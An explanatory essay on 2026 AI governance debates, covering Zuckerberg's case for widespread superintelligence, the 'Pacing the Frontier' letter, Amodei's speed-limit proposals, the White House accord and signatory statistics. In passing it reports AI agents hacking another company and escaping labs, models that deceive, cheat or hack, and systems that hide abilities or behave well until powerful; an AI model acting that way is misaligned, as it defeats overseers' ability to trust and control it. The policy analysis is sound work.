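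Mishcon de Reya found the complaint about distillation hard to accept from an industry that had faced lawsuits for training on allegedly pirated books. The charge of inconsistency is fair, and Anthropic would profit from limits on distillation, but neither point refutes Amodei's claim that distillation helps China catch up. According to The Next Web, he has argued for years that developers lose control of a frontier model once they publish it, so he didn't invent the position in response to Kimi K3.

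### Zuckerberg's case for spreading superintelligence

Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay Zuckerberg published on 10 August, goes much further than the letter. He uses "superintelligence" loosely, for AI "beyond human capacity", and expects people to be using it within a few years. He wants everyone to have a personal agent, a tutor and tools for invention, all free or affordable. He argues that no company, government or AI system should decide what makes a good life, because people disagree about it. He adds that new ideas rarely come from established institutions alone, and gives the example of the bicycle makers who believed people could fly.

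Zuckerberg predicts that AI will contribute more through invention than through automation. He argues that computing power will always be limited, so it will make sense to use it for valuable new things instead of existing jobs. He plans to sell computing power by auction, which he says will direct it to whatever people "collectively find most valuable". But an auction favours whoever can pay most, and a company that could save $100,000 a year by replacing an employee might easily outbid an amateur inventor. Inventions can also automate existing work. A better way to keep accounts, for example, may eliminate the accountant's job.

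Zuckerberg's case on safety centres on a balance of power, in which people and institutions with competing interests keep each other in check. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when they were wrong, but that trials would be fairer than they are now if everybody had one. Likewise, a single owner of superhuman hacking ability could break into almost anything, but if everyone had it, they would use it to repair their own systems.

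The lawyer example works because a trial has two sides, fixed rules and a judge. The hacking example is also fairly good, provided that people install fixes before attackers find the flaws. But Amodei had explained in January that many AI systems might fail to check each other because companies use similar training methods, which may give their systems the same faults. Suppose ten systems each have a 10% chance of a dangerous flaw. The chance that all ten have one is 1 in 10 billion if the flaws are independent, but could be close to 10% if they all come from a shared method. Billions of personal agents running on a few Meta models would provide much less variety than one might expect from their number, though Zuckerberg also wants several laboratories whose models have different values.

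### Misuse by individuals

Zuckerberg accepts that some people will use AI to do harm, but argues that the police, armed forces and other defenders will have more computing power than criminals, and sometimes better models. He wants companies to give the government versions of new models that are still in training, along with engineers to help it repair critical systems before the public gets access. This could work well against cyberattacks, and it would give officials more warning than a review in the last 30 days before release. He opposes fixed waiting periods because he thinks delaying American releases by even a month could let foreign models pull ahead.

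He is less confident about biological and chemical weapons. He recommends tighter control of dangerous materials and faster approval of new treatments, both of which would help regardless of what governments decide about AI. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so. If harmful cases begin to appear, he would "adjust our strategy".

In his January essay, Amodei explains the rarity of such attacks differently. Making a biological weapon takes expertise, and the few people who have it are usually stable, with promising careers they don't want to lose. AI could give the same ability to people who have the motive but not the skill. To use invented figures, if 10,000 people can make such a weapon and one in a million would want to, the expected number of attackers is 0.01. If AI gives the ability to a billion people, that number rises to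 1,000, and safeguards that stopped 99% of them would still leave 10. If Amodei is right about why attacks have been rare, their past rarity is little reason to expect them to stay rare once everyone has an expert assistant.

Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* objects that Zuckerberg has no plan for harm that people can't learn from and correct, such as an engineered pandemic. (The columnist disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) The objection is especially serious for open models, because a company can't add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded. Like the resilience approach that Narayanan and Kapoor advocate, Zuckerberg's approach is much more convincing for cybercrime than for an engineered virus.

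### AI that improves itself

Zuckerberg also acknowledges that once AI systems can improve themselves, a laboratory that gives them no computing power to do so will fall behind. But he says a self-improving system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from each unit of electricity, and so become more powerful than everyone else combined. His solution is to devote enough computing power to self-improvement to stay competitive while keeping the "significant majority" for people's own goals.

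A majority of the computing power would be far from enough if the gain stayed with the self-improving system. With 10% of the computing power and 100 times the efficiency of the rest, the system would have about 11 times as much effective power as everybody else combined. For people to stay ahead, its share would have to be below about 1%. Sharing each improvement with everyone's agents immediately would remove this advantage, but a system hiding its abilities, or a company trying to stay ahead, would have no reason to share.

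He expects the use of personal agents to solve alignment, because billions of people won't trust agents that act against their interests. Customers will probably notice if an assistant books the wrong flight, but they are much less likely to notice one that behaves well only until it has enough power to act differently. Widespread use is therefore poor evidence that a system would be safe once it had that power. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute told Fortune (2026) that Meta's path led to "human replacement and disempowerment", and asked governments to arrange a pause.

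### What Meta would gain

Platformer's columnist points out that several of Zuckerberg's proposals would help Meta. Export controls on chips would hold back its Chinese rivals, looser rules on training data might help it in court, and legal protection for distillation would let it learn from competitors' models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that Meta has also struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Dave Lee of Bloomberg, quoted in The Week's *Meta* (2026), thinks Meta lacks an all-powerful closed model only because it failed to build a competitive one.

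These are good reasons to check Zuckerberg's claims carefully, but they don't make concentrated power less dangerous. Amodei, who has the opposite commercial interest, put a seizure of power by a dictator or a company third on his list. Meta also acted on part of the essay by announcing the open release of a new model, Muse Glimmer, as Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported.

Zuckerberg partly applies the principle to himself. He says he should not be the sole judge of how Meta releases superintelligence, and he is giving Meta's independent directors the power to approve its safety criteria and review whether each release meets them. But he still controls the company, and a controlling shareholder can normally replace directors who disagree with him.

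## Requests to slow down, July to December 2026

On 28 July 2026, four days after the company heads' letter on open weights, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to help make it possible to slow AI development. Its 1,171 signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI (Jakub Pachocki), Anthropic (Jared Kaplan) and Meta AI (Shengjia Zhao). Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities improve without stopping development. By December, Amodei had called for pacing in two essays, six companies had signed a safety accord at the White House, and Anthropic had postponed work on its next model.

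### Asking for the means to slow down

*Pacing the Frontier* asks only that the United States back international work on "technical and governance tools" that would make it possible to control the speed of automated AI research, and it does not ask anyone to slow down.

They say that AI companies think they may be close to automating AI research. Nobody can predict how much this would speed up progress, but capabilities might grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. Industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time". A person can want an option without expecting to use it, so this is close to the 2015 insurance argument that a small chance of disaster justified a modest precaution.

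Because the request was for the option to slow down, people with quite different views could also sign, including those who opposed a slowdown now but wanted their government to be capable of one. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world is in a "deadly race" and must coordinate to slow down in order to survive. Laura Weidinger of Google asked only that people be intentional about how they introduce AI.

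The tools for a slowdown may not be ready in time. The signatories say the world lacks them, and international agreements usually take years, while the companies think automated research could be close. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing the tools voluntarily, without waiting for the government. The signatories don't specify what level of ability, or what kind of accident, should trigger a slowdown, so governments would still have to settle that before using the tools.

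### Why no company wants to slow down first

According to *Pacing the Frontier*, every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Economists call this a collective-action problem. All competitors would be better off if they all held back, but each gains by carrying on. The table uses invented numbers to show the problem for two equally strong companies, A and B. Higher numbers are better, and the first number in each pair is A's.

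| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B paces, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by pacing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both paced.

Inspection and penalties can change these payoffs, but a promise to pace doesn't. If inspectors catch a company that races with probability *p*, and the penalty lowers its payoff by *F*, the expected payoff from racing falls by *pF*. Pacing becomes the better choice, whatever the rival does, once *pF* is greater than 1. A penalty of 2 is enough only if inspectors catch more than half of all violations. The signatories therefore need both technical tools to detect violations and governance tools to penalize them.

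Some executives may fear losing control of their own systems so much that racing alone doesn't appeal to them. If they value racing alone at 2.5 instead of 4, a company that expects its rival to pace will want to pace too. But it still gets the worst result, 1, if it paces and the rival doesn't. With these numbers, it should pace only if it thinks its rival has more than a two in three chance of pacing. In this case, trust matters more than penalties. Schulman said he signed partly to establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate, which could raise each company's confidence in the others.

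The table includes only the companies' interests. The public would bear much of the damage from a serious accident, so it may want both companies to slow down even when both are content to race. A government that cares about the public therefore has a reason to intervene regardless of what the companies want.

### Sanders and the companies' own promises

Senator Bernie Sanders took a more direct approach. In a letter of 10 August to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg, Sanders (2026) argued that they should stop because they had said they would. He quoted a promise from each company:

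- Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause scaling, or delay deployment, whenever its ability to scale outstripped its ability to follow its safety procedures.
- Meta said in 2025 that it would stop developing a frontier system that reached its critical risk threshold if it could not mitigate the risk.
- OpenAI said in 2025 that it would halt further development of AI with "critical" capabilities until strong safeguards were in place.

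None of the quoted passages makes an exception for competition. A company that promised to stop when its own system became too dangerous can't easily excuse itself by citing competition from rivals, so the collective-action problem is a weaker defence against Sanders than against a general request to slow down.

But the promises have conditions, and Sanders mostly asserts that the companies have met them. He points out that OpenAI's models had hacked another company, that Anthropic and Meta had reported similar escapes, and that researchers had used AI to create new viruses. These events bear directly on whether the safeguards work. He also quotes the head of the CIA, who had compared AI models to "digital nuclear weapons", but a comparison can't show that a particular model has crossed a threshold. Someone would have to test the model against the company's written definition, and the companies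 normally do this themselves. Anthropic also wrote the safety procedures that its promise refers to.

Sanders asked the three men to "Pause AI development" and warned that the Senate would act if they didn't. The employees' request, which he described as a "pause button", had been much milder. His letter shows the limits of voluntary promises, since a company that decides when its own promise applies can always decide that it doesn't apply yet.

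### Amodei's change of mind

On 12 September, Amodei went further than the employees' request. In June he had called for compulsory tests before release, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons.

One was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) later supported this claim. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI's help with research. It reported considerable uncertainty because much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

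The other reason was the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned group of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. For that to happen, the agents would have to become much more capable while developers failed to make them much better behaved. This is reasonable to fear if capabilities are improving twice as fast as before and alignment research isn't.

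He proposes three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. These outside assessors check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help because it is legally difficult.
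3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that both sides comply.

Pacing here means taking enough time to make each system safe and letting outsiders confirm it, not halting training. In the table's terms, embedded evaluators would make a company that breaks its word more likely to be caught, and the other two steps would bring its rivals into the agreement.

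Amodei wanted extra time in 2026, though he had thought the idea made little sense in 2023. He argues that researchers could have done little with the time then, because models couldn't act coherently in the world, and couldn't deceive, cheat or hack to any significant degree. He compares studying the alignment of those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show all these behaviors, so researchers can examine how the faults arise and test remedies. He thinks one or two extra years, well used, could greatly reduce the danger.

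Amodei's argument works well for laboratory research, but much less well for governance. Governments can design a chip registry, train inspectors or negotiate with China without a deceptive model to study. If they had started this work in 2023, the employees might not have had to ask for the tools in 2026. The argument also requires careful timing, because models capable enough to teach researchers about deception are also more dangerous than the models of 2023.

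If his estimate of one or two years is right, it would matter a great deal. Even if AI could eventually prevent every death, a two-year delay would save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about 1.5 percentage points. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, so he has more reason than most people to take the harm of delay seriously.

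In a commentary with the same title as the essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the education writer Stephen Downes (2026) doubted that the proposed measures address the risk Amodei describes. If a dangerous botnet could be 6 to 12 months away, an agreement with China is unlikely to come first. Anthropic's evaluators also can't see what happens inside other companies.

### "Free to slow down" and the antitrust suit

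David Sacks, the former White House adviser who had accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, replied that the companies were already free to slow down. This is true of each company separately, but it doesn't answer Amodei's complaint that a company that slows down alone loses ground without slowing the others. Anthropic had said earlier, in a passage Downes quotes, that one laboratory's pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating a wider process of deliberation.

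The companies are much less free to slow down together. Antitrust law stops competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, because such agreements usually leave customers with worse products or higher prices. On 18 September, six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

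A lawsuit shows only what the plaintiffs believe, and several executives can praise an idea without agreeing to anything. But company lawyers will notice that even public praise led to a suit, and a signed agreement to delay better models would give plaintiffs much stronger evidence. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman thought safety work didn't have to wait for one. In November most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would help most if it distinguished sharing safety methods, which customers have little reason to fear, from jointly setting release dates.

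### Who should set the pace

Altman and Musk responded favourably to the essay. Michael Parekh (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, reports in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that Demis Hassabis and Satya Nadella also agreed within hours, while Jensen Huang dissented and Washington soon dismissed the idea as a "hoax". The support from rivals was a change from 2023, when no leading laboratory would pause. It was also easy to give, because a company that welcomes pacing in public but keeps racing gets the same result in the table as one that says nothing.

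Dave Karpf, who had criticised Andreessen's manifesto three years earlier, objected to letting any of these people decide. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition can make the risks worse, and that regulation can change what companies find profitable. But Anthropic was winning that competition, preparing for an initial public offering (IPO) and claiming a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf doesn't think an industry can restrain itself when restraint costs it money, even if Amodei is sincere. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a summary on his site, Karpf (2026) wrote that Amodei was very concerned about the danger but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO".

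Karpf's most useful objection is to Amodei's comparison of evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf says banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish a bank that ignores them, but no such power backs an evaluator invited in by Anthropic. This is the second half of the problem in the table. Even if evaluators catch every violation, *pF* is zero when *F* is zero, so the only penalty is bad publicity.

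METR's assessment that autumn also shows how a company can limit what evaluators tell the public. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it left out. Anthropic's reason is sensible, since publishing ways to speed up progress would defeat the purpose of pacing. But outsiders have to take METR's word for much of the case. A government agency with access to the full version could check METR's reasoning without making the confidential evidence public.

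Karpf is less fair to Amodei's programme as a whole. Amodei asked governments to require other companies to accept embedded evaluators, and in June he had wanted governments to be able to block unsafe releases, so he would accept some of the penalties that Karpf finds missing. They still disagree about who should lead, because Karpf wants the state to set the rules and thinks people should stop entrusting Amodei with so much power.

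### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord was not an agreement to slow down. The companies were Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* lists their representatives at the meeting, including Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg and Huang. Greg Brockman attended for OpenAI.

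The companies committed themselves to four layers of oversight for their frontier models:

- internal controls on how they develop and use the models
- internal audits of whether those controls work
- audits by independent outsiders
- supervision by the company's board

The accord's name is confusing because Trump had decided to call AI "Super Intelligence". The companies' commitments concern the supervision of frontier models, both those they already sell and future ones, whereas the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence called for prohibiting something that nobody had yet built.

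The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), so the companies can leave or ignore it without breaking any law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms critically: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) uses the phrase "morally binding" and reports that the signatories left room for later legislation. The White House was considering whether to give the commitments legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

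Of the four layers, outside audits could do the most for pacing. Amodei later said that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. If independent auditors publish comparisons of what companies do with what they promised, each company will know more about whether its rivals are being careful. Internal controls and audits help catch mistakes, but rivals have little reason to believe a company's own report about itself. Boards vary, and Meta's directors supervise Mark Zuckerberg, who controls the company.

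But the accord does not limit how fast anyone may develop AI. A company could pass every audit while moving as fast as it could, as long as its controls worked as it described them. This probably explains why Huang, who had disagreed with Amodei's plan, could sit down with him.

### Amodei's five principles for a law

Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November, four weeks after elections that would give the Democrats control of both houses of Congress in January. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported that Democratic leaders had joined calls for a law, though the White House might resist one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five elements for it, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

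1. Companies would assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally. They would also disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, would have to examine the models. The government could block a release, and also training or internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. Embedded evaluators with employee-like access would be compulsory.
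4. A "speed limit" would restrict how quickly companies can use a new model to build better ones.
5. Companies whose models reached certain levels of capability could not train or deploy them without matching improvements in safety and security.

The power to block internal use fixes an important weakness in the summer's plans, which dealt mostly with releases. It also provides some of the penalties that Karpf had found missing in September.

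Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum and let states go further in most areas, and he would not exempt companies from liability just for complying with it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees on both points. These provisions are evidence against the charge of regulatory capture, because a company writing rules to benefit itself would probably prefer a single national rulebook and protection from lawsuits. Mowshowitz is much less impressed by Anthropic's strategy of leading the industry by example. He considers the safety standards it is leading others towards "woefully inadequate", and points out that a leading company also drives its rivals to build faster.

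Amodei still rejects stopping or pausing AI development, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable" because an authoritarian state might then build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely.

### How the speed limit would work

The speed limit is the new element of the five, and Parekh thinks no head of a frontier laboratory had proposed one before. Recursive self-improvement comes in degrees. Companies have used models for years to filter data and make chips run more efficiently. At the extreme, a model would build its successor, which would build the next one, without any person understanding the process. Amodei thinks this would be dangerous and wants to limit self-improvement before it gets that far. Under his proposal, a company that trains a significantly more capable model would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before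 using it to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer.

A simple calculation shows what such a wait does. Suppose a new model makes researchers *s* times as fast as the previous one did. During a wait of *d* days they carry on at the old speed, so the next model arrives later by

*d* × (1 − 1/*s*) days

If the new model doubles a company's research speed, a 60-day wait delays its successor by 30 days. If it makes research 20% faster, the delay is 10 days. The limit therefore causes little delay while AI helps moderately, and more as self-improvement speeds up. However fast the models become, a company could complete only about six rounds of self-improvement a year with a 60-day wait, or four with a 90-day wait.

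That guarantee depends on the phrase "significantly more capable". A company could release many small improvements to its researchers, each too minor to trigger the wait, and get most of the benefit of a new model without waiting. Lifland's team estimated the effect of the wait, generously assuming that it applied to every small improvement from January 2027. Lifland reports median delays of about two months for the full automation of AI research and about 3.5 to 5 months for the automation of nearly all white-collar work, with wide uncertainty. To achieve even these delays, a regulator would need to measure small improvements reliably.

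Lifland welcomes the wait but wants a longer one. He would rather limit the computing power companies may use for AI research than have officials judge whether each model is safe enough. A limit on research computing is easier to check than a judgement about safety, though it would slow careful and careless research equally unless regulators exempted alignment work. His preferred policy goes well beyond Amodei's. The United States would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume, but as slowly as it could without losing.

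### What Anthropic did on its own

Anthropic also announced voluntary steps, which Amodei calls experiments and not permanent commitments. Parekh lists them:

- For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research aimed at more capable models. Safety and security work can go ahead.
- It has postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment.
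- It is moving over 100 more technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, after dozens had already moved.
- It has restricted the computing clusters that hold its most sensitive models, and has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues.
- It has paused the general release of new frontier models until its systems for detecting misuse improve.

Postponing the training run delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, Lifland estimates, although it looks like the biggest sacrifice and Amodei stresses that American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is short because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks his figure is slightly too low. By contrast, the 14-day wait would delay fully automated AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of most office work by about four, if Anthropic kept it up throughout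 the period of rapid progress. The pause in releases protects the public from misuse, but it doesn't stop the company from improving its models internally.

Fourteen days is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants the law to require. A company that thinks everyone should wait 60 days may reasonably wait less when its rivals don't wait at all, so this isn't necessarily hypocrisy. But it does show how little a well-disposed company will give up on its own. Investors were not alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, though share prices can move in a morning for many reasons.

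### Deciding what to measure

Limiting the rate of progress requires a way to measure progress. The 2023 pause letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4", and the obvious measure, the computation used in training, has since become less informative. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), published on 4 December, reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and that better algorithms have contributed more to recent gains than extra computation has.

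Kaplan was replying to Pachocki, who in November had proposed another measure, pretraining loss. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next fragment of a text. Its loss is the average of −ln *P*, where *P* is the probability it gave to the fragment that came next. Researchers often convert this to perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely fragments. If the loss falls from 2.3 to 2.2, perplexity falls from about 10 to about 9.

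Pachocki published figures showing how OpenAI's loss had fallen since GPT-3.5, and Kaplan responded by publishing the equivalent figures for Anthropic. Laboratories rarely share such figures. Pachocki proposed that each company adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a certain milestone in understanding and monitoring its AI. Each company would make its promise separately, which might be easier to defend in an antitrust case than a joint agreement, although plaintiffs could still argue that matching promises amount to an agreement.

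Loss has a clear advantage over computation, because it falls when algorithms improve as well as when training runs grow. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but warns that a complete pacing system would have to make up for its drawbacks as a limit. One drawback is that, by definition, loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. Companies then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful work, to teach it to solve scientific problems and write code. A company could therefore stay at a fixed limit on loss for a year and still produce a model that is far better at programming or hacking.

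Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three other figures: the share of AI research done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These relate more closely than loss does to the danger Amodei describes, but they also depend more on the company's own records, so embedded evaluators need to check them. The division of computing power is especially useful for a policy like Lifland's, because inspectors could not enforce a limit on research computing without it. Kaplan considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which suggests that such a limit would have a real effect.

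### Whether one company should stop anyway

All these proposals assume that a company gains little by stopping alone. Some campaigners disagree, and in autumn 2026 Scott Alexander attacked their position in *Against SURA*, a post on LessWrong. SURA is his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". He defines it as the view that any company, employee or country that takes the danger seriously must stop building advanced AI, whether or not others do.

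Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed with Alexander in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), which sets out Alexander's reasoning before answering it. Alexander calls a worldwide pause Plan A. He thinks it is the best outcome and worth working for, but will probably fail. Plan C is everything people can do to survive if Plan A fails, mainly having AI companies that take alignment seriously. He argues that if the careful companies stop and their careful employees resign, the careless ones will build superintelligence and Plan C will fail too. Alexander therefore wants people to campaign for a pause without giving up their positions in the race.

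Mowshowitz accepts that Plan A may fail and calls this Alexander's best argument. He replies that people helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason to continue. When an employee resigns and explains why, he argues, politicians and the public pay attention, which makes a pause more likely. Staying also has a downside, because a careful company that advances the frontier uses up time that everybody else needs. He thinks Alexander is too quick to assume that helping Plan A hurts Plan C. A few public resignations are very different from the disappearance of every careful company, and they might push the remaining companies to behave better. Mowshowitz concedes that extreme versions of SURA could do harm.

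Much of the disagreement depends on how much safer the careful company is. In an invented example, the chance of disaster is 10% if the careful company wins the race, 30% if a careless one wins, and 2% if everyone pauses, which can happen only if the careful company stops first. Stopping then reduces the risk only if it has more than a 71% chance of bringing about a general pause, which seems far too optimistic. But if the careless company's risk is 12% instead of 30%, the threshold falls to 20%. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic's standards are anywhere near good enough, so he sees less to lose if the company stops.

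The economics writer Nicholas Decker agreed with Alexander. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, Decker (2026) argues that precautions require money and time, which only companies with a comfortable lead can spare. If the leaders paused, he argues, their competitors would catch up and everyone would take more risks. He also thinks AI will have no realistic way of killing everybody for at least three years. If he is right, the leaders could use their advantage for safety later, but governments would also have more time to arrange a pause.

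Vitalik Buterin, who had proposed defensive accelerationism, was troubled by where Alexander's argument leads. In Plan C, the good companies build dangerous AI as fast as they can, use their lead to make it safer, and release it just before the careless ones catch up. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) finds this functionally almost identical to the plan of an American nationalist who wants to win the race outright. Each believes his own side is good and should therefore get there first. The comparison is a reason to be suspicious of Alexander's argument, because nearly everyone in a race can say the same about themselves, but it doesn't refute the argument, since one side might really be safer.

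Alexander answered that he had been misread. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes him as saying that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause that the most safety-minded companies arrange among themselves. He accepts that those companies might fail to agree. They would also have to negotiate under the antitrust law that the subscribers were already using against them.

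Geoffrey Irving's conditional pause, which one company starts alone and ends if nobody follows, avoids some of these difficulties. The company needs no agreement with a competitor, and it risks losing a few months of its lead instead of the whole race. In the invented example, if a failed attempt raised the risk only from 10% to 12%, even a careful company with careless rivals should try a conditional pause when the chance of success is above 20%. Irving accuses Alexander of attacking a weaker version of the idea, but he admits that a conditional pause is not simply easier to ask for. The company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were really slowing down, and companies seldom act on such evidence.

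## Who signs, why, and how the texts persuade

Anyone with an email address can sign most of the Future of Life Institute's letters, but only employees of frontier AI companies could sign *Pacing the Frontier*, so the totals in the table are not directly comparable. The counts for the two July 2026 letters are Willison's, from 2 August.

| Text | Organiser or author | Signatories | Harm or benefit claimed | Request | View of regulation |
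|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research letter, January 2015 | Future of Life Institute | 11,251, led by AI researchers | Huge benefits, unnamed "pitfalls" | More research on safe AI | None given |
| Asilomar AI Principles, January 2017 | Future of Life Institute | 5,720, led by AI researchers | Catastrophic risks, arms races | 23 norms for developers | No regulator or penalties |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | 31,810, from professors to the general public | Propaganda, lost jobs, loss of control | Pause of at least six months | Wants regulators, audits, liability |
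| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Over 350 at launch, mainly researchers and company heads | Extinction | Make the risk a global priority | None given |
| Techno-Optimist Manifesto, October 2023 | Marc Andreessen | One | Growth and cures, deaths if AI slows | Faster progress | Hostile |
| Statement on openness, October 2023 | Mozilla | 1,821 researchers, executives and campaigners | Safety through scrutiny, danger of concentrated power | Keep AI open | Fears rushed rules |
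| Right to Warn, June 2024 | AI company staff | 13 current and former employees | Risks from inequality to extinction, hidden by secrecy | Freedom for staff to speak out | Finds oversight too weak |
| Call for red lines, September 2025 | Campaigners | Over 300 prominent people | Uses and behaviours too dangerous to allow | International red lines by the end of 2026 | Wants enforceable bans |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | 71,390, from AI scientists to clergy and the public | Harms from economic obsolescence to extinction | Prohibition until science and the public approve | Wants a ban |
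| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Future of Life Institute and allies | Over 900 people, 313 organisations | Replacement of people | 33 principles, including a prohibition | Wants strict standards and criminal penalties |
| Open-weights letter, July 2026 | Microsoft and other companies | 235 companies and organisations | Cheaper AI, more competition | Support for open models | Opposes "premature restrictions" |
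| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | AI company staff, two non-profits | 1,324 employees | AI research that outruns human control | Tools for pacing | Wants a US-backed international effort |
| The Future is for Everyone, August 2026 | Mark Zuckerberg | One | Invention by everyone, danger of concentrated power | Spread superintelligence widely | Opposes fixed waiting periods |
| We Must Pace the Frontier, September 2026 | Dario Amodei | One | Loss of control, cyberattacks | Slower progress that outsiders check | Wants compulsory evaluators |

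The most drastic request, a prohibition on superintelligence, has the most signatures. Most of the people who signed it don't build AI and would give up nothing at work if governments agreed, which may help explain the number.

### What a signature shows

At a minimum, a signature shows that a real person agreed to join a list. The Future of Life Institute checks email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a staff member review the names. It calls a signature "verified" only if it has contacted the person directly or found a public declaration.

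The launch list of *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. The employer counts include the anonymous signatures. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces Andrew Trask's estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, of the share of each company's staff that had signed by that evening.

| Employer | Signatures at launch | Share of the list | Signatures that evening | Staff on LinkedIn | Share of staff |
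|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | – | – | – |
| Others | 18 | 2% | – | – | – |

Anthropic's employees were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's. The Google figure is the least reliable, because the headcount seems to cover only Google DeepMind, but the signatories include people from other divisions, such as Google Cloud. The true share of Google's staff is much lower.

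Nine in ten Anthropic employees had not signed by that evening, but they weren't necessarily opposed. Some may not have seen the letter, and Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people. The list is therefore good evidence that some of the industry's top scientists are worried, but we can't infer much from it about what the average employee thinks.

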